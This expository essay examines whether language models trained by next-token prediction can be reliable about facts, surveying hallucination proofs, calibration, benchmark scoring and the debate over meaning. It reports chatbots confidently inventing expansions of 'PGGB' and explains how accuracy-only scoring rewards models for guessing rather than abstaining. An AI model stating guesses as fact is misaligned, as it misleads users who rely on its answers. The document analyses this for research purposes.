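# Whether next-token prediction can support reliable reasoning about known facts

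## What next-token prediction is and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. The model is given part of a passage and trained to assign a high probability to whatever comes next, whether or not it is true. This is called next-token prediction. Some computer scientists have concluded that a system trained this way tracks what people are likely to write rather than what is true, and will therefore make mistakes even about facts that its training texts contain. Others answer that a model must already learn many facts to predict text well, and that later training can teach it to use them properly. The dispute is partly empirical and partly about what the phrase "next-token predictor"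 covers.

### The prediction objective

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Developers fix the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model of the same name with a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens.

At every position in a text the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Training then compares this output with the token that actually stands there. If the model gave that token probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log p$. This is zero when $p$ is 1, about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01, so confident misses cost a lot. The loss for a text $x_1, x_2, \dots$ is the sum of the penalties:

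$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Training makes small changes to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce this sum over trillions of tokens. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Minimising the loss therefore makes the training texts as probable as possible under the model. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes this as density estimation, meaning that the model fits the distribution of its corpus.

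The model uses the same computation to write text. It receives a prompt and outputs probabilities for the next token. A selection rule picks one token and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model cannot go back and change earlier tokens, so it can only fix a bad start by writing a correction later in the text.

An invented example shows what the objective does and does not record. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur a hundred times in the training texts, followed 90 times by "Canberra" and 10 times by "Sydney", and treat each city as one token. If the model gives Canberra probability $q$ and Sydney the rest, its average loss is

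$$-0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.9/q = 0.1/(1-q)$, hence $q = 0.9$, where the loss is about 0.325. A model that gave Canberra 0.99 would be nearer the truth but would have a higher loss, about 0.470, because the loss on each of the ten Sydneys rises from 2.3 to 4.6. Complete certainty in the right answer would make the loss infinite. If the counts were reversed, the best predictor would give Sydney 0.9, because the objective depends on how often people write something and has no term for whether it is true.

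The example somewhat understates what real models can do, because they use far more than five words of context. If most of the Sydney answers come from lists of common mistakes, a model that can tell such a list from an atlas will lower its loss by giving Canberra nearly all the probability in the atlas and much less in the list. Prediction therefore rewards some sensitivity to which texts are trustworthy. The answer also depends on how the next token is selected. In the example, always taking the most probable token yields Canberra every time, whereas drawing at random from the probabilities yields Sydney one time in ten.

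Still, a model that has learned to recognise contexts has also learned when an error is the expected continuation. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers, each followed by an explanation of the mistake. A model trained only on prediction may therefore complete "Answer:" with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong, and its training objective would not count this as a failure. Cleaning up the training data would not remove this behaviour, because the wrong answers are a legitimate part of the textbooks.

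A model can assign a high probability to a falsehood even if every sentence in its corpus is true. Liu and colleagues imagine a corpus that states that brand A's shoes are red a thousand times as often as it states that brand B's are blue. A model may learn the shortcut that shoes are red and apply it to brand B, which produces what they call a "low-probability truth" and a "high-probability falsehood". This could not happen at the exact minimum of the loss, because the formula treats the two brands as separate contexts. Their argument concerns where training ends up in practice, when the rare fact contributes so little to the total loss that there is hardly any pressure to learn it.

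### What happens after pretraining

Developers don't release the bare predictor, which researchers call a base model, as a chatbot without putting it through further stages. The Microsoft AI report describes a recent model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and other text, then trained on 3.55 trillion more in a phase called mid-training, with extra weight on science, mathematics and code. Both phases train the model to predict the next token. According to Microsoft AI, they give the model "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but do not specify how it should behave.

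The usual next step is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. Chan and colleagues explain that the model is still trained by next-token prediction, but only the tokens of the response count towards the loss, and special markers separate the user's words from the model's. *gpt oss*, OpenAI's documentation for a family of openly released models, describes a vocabulary in which some tokens exist only to mark up conversations. Because the text after the response marker is always a successful answer in this training data, the most likely continuation now tends to be the correct one. Many developers also add preference tuning, which shows the model a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

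Reinforcement learning departs further from next-token prediction. The model writes a complete answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This doesn't require human-written text to match. In the Canberra example, if the grader awards 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, the expected reward is $q$, the probability that the model answers Canberra. The best value of $q$ is therefore 1, whatever the ratio in the corpus. This works only where somebody can supply a grader that can identify correct answers, which is easier in mathematics than in biography.

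This stage produces reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before answering. The trace is intermediate text in which the model can break a problem into steps, try an approach and drop it. The model then predicts its answer from a context that includes the trace. Microsoft AI trained its model to write such traces by reinforcement learning alone, with no earlier exposure to them. Chan and colleagues note that some developers skip instruction tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

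"Just a next-token predictor" accurately describes the output of today's models, which still emit one token after another, but it describes only part of their training. The contribution of the other part, reinforcement learning, can be measured to some extent because pretraining loss does not depend on it, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two models with equal pretraining loss predict equally well, so any difference in their abilities must come from something else. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain due to reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov did a related calculation for reasoning models whose parameters are public,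 holding constant their perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Their capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

Prediction still matters, though. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the same data, which cover 13 OpenAI base models, and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. These findings concern general capability. OpenAI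 measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the results are almost no evidence of whether a model gets facts such as capital cities right.

Some writers think the phrase "next-token prediction" misleads even where it is accurate. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, calls the emphasis on it a "confusion of levels". He argues that a human brain predicts sensory input at the level where a model predicts tokens, and nobody takes that to settle what a person can think. His argument is a reason not to infer a limit on ability directly from the training objective, but it gives no reason to trust a model's facts. Chan and colleagues make the more practical point that findings about base models may not hold for models with further training, since developers have optimised the two for different things. Much of the published evidence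 on reasoning comes from base models alone.

### Stored, recalled, used, admitted

A model can get a fact wrong for several reasons, and an accuracy score alone does not distinguish between them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that fails to answer "Oasis" may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in only one direction, so that it can say where Oasis first played but cannot name the band when given the club.

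Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context like the text it was trained on. They test for this by giving the model a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and asking it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question about it. The model attempts each task eight times, and more than half of its gradable responses to at least one task must be right. It may not write out any reasoning first, because it might then work the answer out from other facts. Recall means producing an encoded fact when asked in a different wording or direction. The researchers deliberately set a higher bar for knowing a fact than for encoding it. The model must pass on all of four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed. Because these definitions rest on behaviour, they apply to commercial models whose parameters outsiders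 cannot inspect, but the test might miss a fact that is in the model.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none abstained by saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer.

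A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it turns out to be right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A language model's forecasts are about text. The model that gives Canberra 0.9 is perfectly calibrated about text, since "Canberra" does come next nine times in ten, but it is underconfident about the geographical fact. If the counts were reversed, so that a wrong answer came next nine times in ten, the model would be just as well calibrated about text and badly overconfident in a falsehood. Good calibration in pretraining therefore doesn't ensure good calibration about the world, except where the texts are mostly right.

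Four questions follow, and the Australian example will do for all of them:

- Has the model stored the fact? It has if it can finish a sentence about Australia's capital much like those it was trained on.
- Can it recall the fact? Ask which country has Canberra as its capital.
- Does it use the fact correctly in reasoning? Ask whether Australia's capital lies north or south of Sydney. This is a multi-hop question, one that requires combining two or more facts, and a model might have both of them and still fail to join them up.
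- Does it admit what it does not know? Ask for the birthday of a Canberra resident who has never appeared in print.

Calderon and colleagues suggest larger models or broader training data where encoding fails, and changes to later training where recall fails. Teaching a model to abstain by saying "I don't know" is more contentious. Liu and colleagues object that it conceals the model's factual errors without resolving them. They are right if the aim is a model that knows more, but Kalai and colleagues want a model whose statements one can rely on, and the objection is not relevant to that aim.

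### When a guess pays

Whether a model ought to abstain depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer scores +1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-L$. A guess with chance $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p - L(1-p)$. That is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty $L$ | A guess pays when $p$ exceeds | Expected score of a guess at $p = 0.6$ | Better choice at $p = 0.6$ |
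|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | guess |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | guess |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | abstain |

Ordinary accuracy gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer, so guessing is worthwhile whenever a model has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of the popular benchmarks they reviewed score models this way. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to choose the ones that guess.

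Pretraining gives a model no better incentive to say "I don't know." A base model gives that phrase only as much probability as it has in similar places in the training texts, and people rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. Stating a penalty also has limited benefit, because the model needs a fair estimate of its own $p$ to apply the rule. If it estimates its chance of being right at 0.9 when it is actually 0.6, it will still guess at $L = 3$ and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

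### A strong claim and a weak one

Critics of next-token prediction make claims that differ widely in strength. The strong claim is that no model trained this way can be reliable about facts, regardless of its size or later training. The weak claim is that prediction alone leaves predictable gaps, which other training, better scoring or outside help may or may not close.

The strong claim is false if taken literally. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would still generate one token at a time and, as Kalai and colleagues remark, would never state a falsehood. The output format therefore cannot by itself rule out reliability. A defensible version of the claim has to concern models that are useful as well as truthful, and has to identify something in how they learn or generate text that further training cannot repair. It also needs a standard that a model could pass or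 fail in a test, such as being rarely wrong and usually silent when unsure. Requiring a model never to be wrong would be too strict, since no encyclopedia meets that standard.

Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, is the best-known proponent of the strong claim. He argues that errors build up as a model writes token after token. Adam Kalai and co-authors defend the weak claim. They prove that pretraining creates statistical pressure towards certain errors, but deny that hallucination is an inherent defect. OpenAI's plain-language summary of their work, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* that language models cannot guarantee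 correctness and should work alongside symbolic tools that check their output. Reliability does not usually require a guarantee, so his view is compatible with a low error rate. Others think prediction plus further training suffices. Among them, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to stating the view in general terms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes the other methods used to build modern AI as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus, though he is writing about intelligence in general and makes no promise about facts.

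## Proofs that a text predictor will misstate some facts

The weak claim, that prediction alone leaves predictable gaps, has a mathematical proof for at least one kind of fact. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that fits its training texts well must generate falsehoods about arbitrary facts missing from those texts, even if every sentence in the texts is true. The proof does not cover poor predictors of text, some of which never err. One example is a model that always outputs "I don't know". OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the work adds another, a model that only recites passages from an error-free corpus.

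### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The proof compares two tasks, writing a valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into $|V|$ valid texts, which form the set $V$, and $|E|$ errors, which form the set $E$. For a question about someone's birthday, $V$ contains the true date and $E$ the false ones. The training texts come from a distribution $p$ that assigns zero probability to every error. The trained model is another distribution, $\hat p$. Its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it assigns to the texts in $E$.

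Now imagine an exam in the judging task, which Kalai and colleagues call the "is it valid?" problem. Toss a fair coin. On heads, draw a text from $p$, which is sure to be valid. On tails, pick one of the errors, all being equally likely. The examinee has to label the text "valid" or "error". Nobody trained the language model for this exam, but its probabilities supply an answer: label a text $x$ "valid" if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, and "error" otherwise. The threshold $1/|E|$ is what each error would get if a model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the chance that this classifier mislabels an exam text. Theorem 1 then states:

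$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The term $\delta$ measures calibration. Let $T$ be the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability greater than $1/|E|$. Then $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, the gap between how often the model produces texts in $T$ and how often the source of its training data does.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept an error, which has a probability of only $1/(2|E|)$ of coming up in the exam but more than $1/|E|$ under the model. Each accepted error therefore adds more than twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The classifier can also reject valid texts. If these have a total probability $b$ under $p$, they add $b/2$ to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. By the definition of $\delta$, the model must place at least $b - \delta$ of its own probability on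 texts at or below the threshold. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this can go to valid texts, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $b - \delta - |V|/|E|$, falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

The errors come from fitting the distribution of the texts. The argument does not refer to tokens or to word-by-word writing, so a model that produced entire documents at once would face the same bound. Because any distribution over whole texts factors into next-word probabilities, word-by-word output matters no more statistically for a model than for a human speaker, as OpenAI remarks in the preprint.

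### One birthday, worked through

A person's birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, excluding 29 February. If the birthday is missing from the training data, the model has no information about it and gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the exam, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = 1/2$. No date is above the threshold, so $T$ is empty and $\delta = 0$. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, or 0.99725, and the model's true error rate is 364/365, or 0.99726.

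One might hope to cure this by putting plenty of "I don't know" into the training texts. Suppose that the source gives the true date 80% of the time and "I don't know" the other 20%. Both count as valid, so $|V| = 2$ and $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. Here are four models that might result:

| What the model writes | $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Bound on err | Actual err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
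| "I don't know" 20% of the time, otherwise a random date | 0.4 | 0 | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| "I don't know" 20% of the time, otherwise the true date | 0 | 0 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Always the same wrong date | 0.501 | 1 | −0.003 | 1 |

A negative bound carries no information. The model that mixes "I don't know" with random dates abstains as often as the corpus does, and almost every date it gives is wrong. The abstentions in the corpus therefore reduce its errors only in proportion to how common they are. The model that always abstains makes no errors, but it abstains far more often than the corpus does, so its $\delta$ is large. A large $\delta$ doesn't show that a model is honest, since the model that always gives the same wrong date has an even larger one.

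Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small $\delta$ after pretraining. If we multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one, the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor has magnitude $\delta$. So if $\delta$ is not zero, some such adjustment would lower the loss, and a model flexible enough to make it should have done so by the end of training. A small $\delta$ is a modest requirement, since a model that gives every text the same probability also meets it.

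### Why facts seen once matter

Theorem 1 does not determine how large $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is. Theorem 3 does so for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern predicts. Each question in this setting has one right answer, chosen at random from a list of candidates and independently of all the other answers. Birthdays fit this description well. The training data are $N$ examples, each a question with either its answer or an abstention. A question is a singleton if exactly one example answers it, and the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

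$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

With less data, the guaranteed minimum error rate can be well below the singleton rate. The term with $\sqrt{N}$ is about 0.118 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion. With a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed minimum is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.9% for a billion. Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the link between hallucination, one-off facts and calibration.

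An estimator that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 explains why facts seen once predict errors. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 animals, 50 of which belong to species that appear only once in the records. If we pick one record at random and pretend it came last, that animal would have been a new species only if it is one of the 50, because every other species has another record. So the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 5%. Likewise, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates what statisticians call the missing mass, the probability that the next fact from the same source is not in the training data.

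Kalai and colleagues derive errors from missing facts by treating the birthdays absent from the training data as if they were drawn at random after training. They can do this because the trained model cannot depend on those birthdays. Whichever dates the classifier accepts or rejects, its expected error on a question about a missing birthday is then one half. Twice $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is therefore at least about the missing mass, which is about the singleton rate. Theorem 1 then converts this bound on classification error into a lower bound on the model's rate of generating errors.

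The errors in this proof fall on facts the model never saw, not on facts it saw once, which are used only to estimate how many unseen facts there are. The same supplement describes an algorithm that comes close to the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data, including those seen once. For the remaining questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a candidate at random. This algorithm is calibrated, and its error rate is at most about the singleton rate. The theorem therefore puts no limit on how accurate a model can be about any fact in its training data, however rare. Only experiments can show whether real networks store a fact after seeing it once.

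### Capitals, book titles and pronouns

Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training texts, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. As Kalai and colleagues point out, models rarely get capitals wrong. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect errors on well-attested facts. If a model can name Australia's capital but fails when given Canberra and asked for the country, Theorem 3 does not explain the mistake.

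Invented references to books and articles have been among the most notorious hallucinations, even though the singleton rate for titles should be low. Authors publicise their work, so a typical title should appear on a personal page, in a publication index and in other people's bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

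Their framework can accommodate this, because $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ may be large even with unlimited data if models of a given type are bad at the exam. Theorem 4 covers multiple-choice questions with one right answer among $C$ choices and no option to abstain:

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}$$

Here $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest misclassification rate that any classifier built from that type of model can reach. They apply the bound to the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word from only "out of" in both cases. With two choices and an $\mathrm{opt}$ of 1/2, it must be wrong at least half the time when the two sentences are equally common,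 no matter how many examples it was trained on.

Something similar happens when models count letters. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. Models process text as tokens, which are poorly suited to counting letters. So models can get plain, well-documented facts wrong, but the errors in such cases come from a particular design, and a different design may remove them. The trigram model's errors with pronouns disappeared once models could use more than the two previous words.

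### Could a model escape by giving up calibration?

Theorem 3 extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their model writes without a prompt, and their standard example of an arbitrary fact is a post about who ate what for lunch, where and why. They proved that a calibrated model produces false statements of this kind at a rate of at least the share of facts that appear once in the training data, minus correction terms. The corrections are small if there are many training documents and falsehoods far outnumber truths. If half of all lunch posts appear only once in the training data, about half of the lunches the model describes will be fictitious. Kalai and Vempala add that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. They found no statistical reason for errors on types of fact that tend to recur, or on systematic facts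 such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follow from rules a model can learn.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that a badly calibrated model can avoid the bound, but only if it never goes beyond its training data. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside those data. If at most $K$ statements are true and each of the $|U|$ unseen statements is equally likely to be true, that likelihood is at most $K/|U|$, which is tiny. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will therefore mostly produce false ones, and a model that puts all its probability on a single unseen statement has only that tiny chance of being right. More training data do not help as long as the model keeps innovating.

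The proof depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for facts like what strangers ate for lunch, but it fails wherever one fact follows from others. A model that combines two facts it has read into a true sentence nobody has written is innovating in the paper's sense. Das and Srivastava also define a fact as any statement that the source of the training data might contain, so a "fact" need not be true. They trained simple statistical models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rate of hallucination closely tracked the rate of innovation. But they asked the human and AI judges only whether each generated text could be a review, so the result has little bearing on factual accuracy.

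### Learning from correct statements alone

Another group of proofs bears on Das and Srivastava's suggestion that feedback might allow a model to innovate without hallucinating. Pretraining mostly shows a model what people write and seldom marks statements as false, although textbooks with deliberate mistakes are a partial exception. In 1967 E. Mark Gold showed that a learner who sees only correct examples often cannot work out which language they come from. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues extended this result to detecting errors in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025).

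Karbasi and colleagues imagine a detector that reads an endless list of true statements, on which every truth eventually appears, and that can check whether a given model would output a given statement. At each step the detector guesses whether the model ever outputs a falsehood, and it succeeds if its guesses are right from some point on. They proved that success is possible only if the detector could also identify, from the same list, which of the candidate worlds it is in. Few collections of candidate worlds allow that, by a criterion Dana Angluin established in 1980.

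A small invented case shows the difficulty. Suppose the truths are "room 1 exists", "room 2 exists" and so on, either up to some last room or without end, and the model outputs all such sentences without end. The detector reads about room 1, room 2, room 3. If it ever decides that the model is truthful, an adversary can stop adding rooms and repeat the old ones. The list now fits a hotel with a last room, about which the model does state falsehoods. Once the detector changes its verdict, the adversary adds more rooms, and so on for ever. A true statement can rule out a world that is too small to contain it, but never one that is too large. (The paper's own example, in which each world consists of the multiples of some number, is not actually a hard case, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually gives the number away. The theorem doesn't depend on it.)

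Detection becomes possible if someone labels the statements. The detector then receives every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label, and looks for one that is labeled "false" and that the model would output. This always works eventually. Karbasi and colleagues take the result as theoretical support for training models with human feedback, but it rests on the generous assumption that every falsehood the model could output will eventually appear on the list. They leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens if some are wrong. Labels also help a model judge new cases only where truth follows a pattern. In an example from OpenAI, a model trained on millions of pet photographs, each labeled with the pet's birthday, still cannot predict the birthday of the next pet.

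Despite the negative result, a system trained on correct examples need not make false statements. Karbasi and colleagues explain that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection of languages, an algorithm that sees only correct examples can eventually keep producing new correct ones. Producing true statements is therefore easier than certifying that another system produces only true ones. But later work, summarised in OpenAI's preprint, showed that for many classes of language a model that generalises must either output some invalid statements or miss part of the valid range. Staying within a narrow range, like abstaining, reduces errors by giving up coverage. All these results hold only "in the limit", after some unknown number of examples, so they give no error rate for a model trained on a finite amount of data, such as 30 trillion tokens.

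### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, drew the broadest conclusion, that no language model that runs on a computer can be free of hallucination, whatever its architecture, training or data. They used Cantor's diagonal argument. They numbered all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and numbered all possible questions in the same way. They then defined the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model is wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to and including that number, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

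The mathematics is sound but has very little to do with language models. The argument does not depend on prediction or learning, and it applies equally to a search engine or a pocket calculator. Its "truth" is a function constructed to contradict the models, and there is no reason to think that facts about geography are like that. A program can also store any finite list of facts in a table and get all of them right, so its inevitable errors would be on other questions. The argument is stronger for tasks that need more computation than a model performs. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing all $2^n$ strings of length $n$ over two characters. A model whose running time grows only polynomially with $n$ must fail at this once $n$ is large enough. Knowing more facts would not help, because the limit is on how much the model can compute in the time it has.

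In a direct reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely fail in use. Suppose users ask the first question on a list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth will fail about once in every million questions users ask. Suzuki and colleagues proved, without contradicting Xu's theorem, that enough correct training data can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed.

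This is an answer to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, but it is of little practical help. The proof uses an algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores question–answer pairs and returns an empty string for any other question. The amount of data its guarantee requires grows exponentially with question length. For questions of up to 20 letters in a 26-letter alphabet, that is more than $10^{28}$ examples. Suzuki and colleagues present the algorithm as a tool for the proof and do not insist on its use in practice, but they also show that no other method can do much better without assumptions about what the truth is like. They conclude that when a real model hallucinates, the fault is in its data or its algorithm, and that the diagonal argument does not explain it.

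Xu and colleagues formally define a hallucination as any departure from the one correct answer, which taken literally includes "I don't know". In their discussion, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before the argument proves it wrong on one it does answer. They also accept that their general theorem does not apply to a model that receives information about the truth from elsewhere, such as a database. They have shown that error is inevitable in a system that has to answer every question from its training examples alone.

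### How much carries over to a chatbot

Of these proofs, only the statistical ones quantify how often a model errs, so their assumptions need the closest examination. Assuming that the training texts contain no errors makes the result stronger, because a model trained on texts with mistakes will generally copy some of them. Other assumptions are less safe. Kalai and colleagues assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in the training data, and they expect more errors where this fails, but there could also be fewer. People who ask mainly about capitals will encounter fewer errors than the singleton rate implies, and people who ask about their neighbours will encounter more. Real facts are also more closely related to one another than the arbitrary ones in the theorem, so a model can, for example, narrow down someone's year of birth from the year they left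 school. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that such features of the real world might lower the minimum error rate.

Theorem 3 also assumes a closed-book model, which answers from its own parameters without search or supplied documents. The proof requires the model's output to be independent of the missing birthday, and a search that finds the birthday breaks this independence. Theorem 1 still applies to a system with search, as stated in OpenAI's preprint, but $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ can then be small. Without search, a model cannot work out the missing birthday by reasoning longer, though doing so might lead it to abstain.

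Calibration is the assumption that fails most clearly in a finished chatbot. The inequality in Theorem 1 holds for any model, including one that has gone through reinforcement learning. But the reason to expect a small $\delta$ was that pretraining minimises the prediction loss, and reinforcement learning has a different objective. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show that the model was well calibrated before this further training and less so after it. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in their sense, because it must answer "I don't know" much more often than people do in print. It could still be well calibrated about the world if it abstained exactly when its answer would probably be wrong.

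Further training can therefore change a model so that the theorem no longer applies, moving it either towards the model in the table that always abstains or towards the one that always names the same wrong date. The direction depends on what the training rewards, and a score that counts only correct answers rewards guessing.

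## Arguments about meaning, compounding errors and learning to plan

The statistical proofs barely apply to well-documented facts, but critics have other arguments that would. Some say that text alone never connects words to the things they name. Others say that small errors compound as a model writes, or that predicting one token at a time is a bad way to learn to plan.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

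Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, made the best-known argument about meaning in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define the form of language as marks on a page or sounds in the air, and meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent usually concerns something outside language, such as a coconut or a city. Text contains only form, so Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

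They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable, which a clever octopus taps. The octopus has never seen anything on land, but it notices which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander meets an angry bear, has only a few sticks, and asks for advice. The octopus can't give any, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

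Today's chatbots readily give advice about bears because people have written a lot about them. So the octopus failed partly because it had read so little. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who could say that a chatbot repeats advice about bears without knowing what a bear is.

The usual reply is that predicting text well rewards a model for representing the world that the text describes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective novel that names the culprit on its last page. To predict the name, one has to work out who did it. Another example is the distances between a thousand cities. There are 499,500 of them, and people mention them as driving times, flight times or directions. A model could store each distance separately, or it could store two coordinates per city, 2,000 numbers in all, and calculate nearly all the distances from those, including ones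 that nobody has written down. A model that learned the coordinates would predict new sentences about travel better than one that had memorised old sentences, so its loss would be lower.

Neither side's conclusion settles whether a model gets facts right. A printed almanac understands nothing and gives the right capital for every country, whereas plenty of people who know exactly what a city is believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Even if Bender and Koller are right, a model can produce true sentences wherever its training texts support them. What their argument does identify is a missing check. A model with nothing but text can compare a sentence about Canberra with other sentences, but not with Canberra. (Their argument covers only models trained on form alone, so it applies less clearly to a model that also learns from photographs or from the results of running code.)

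This reply shows that a good map would lower the loss, but not that training will find it. As in the example of the red and blue shoes, training can settle on a shortcut instead. Prediction also rewards a model for representing the world as writers describe it, including what they make up in novels and what they commonly get wrong.

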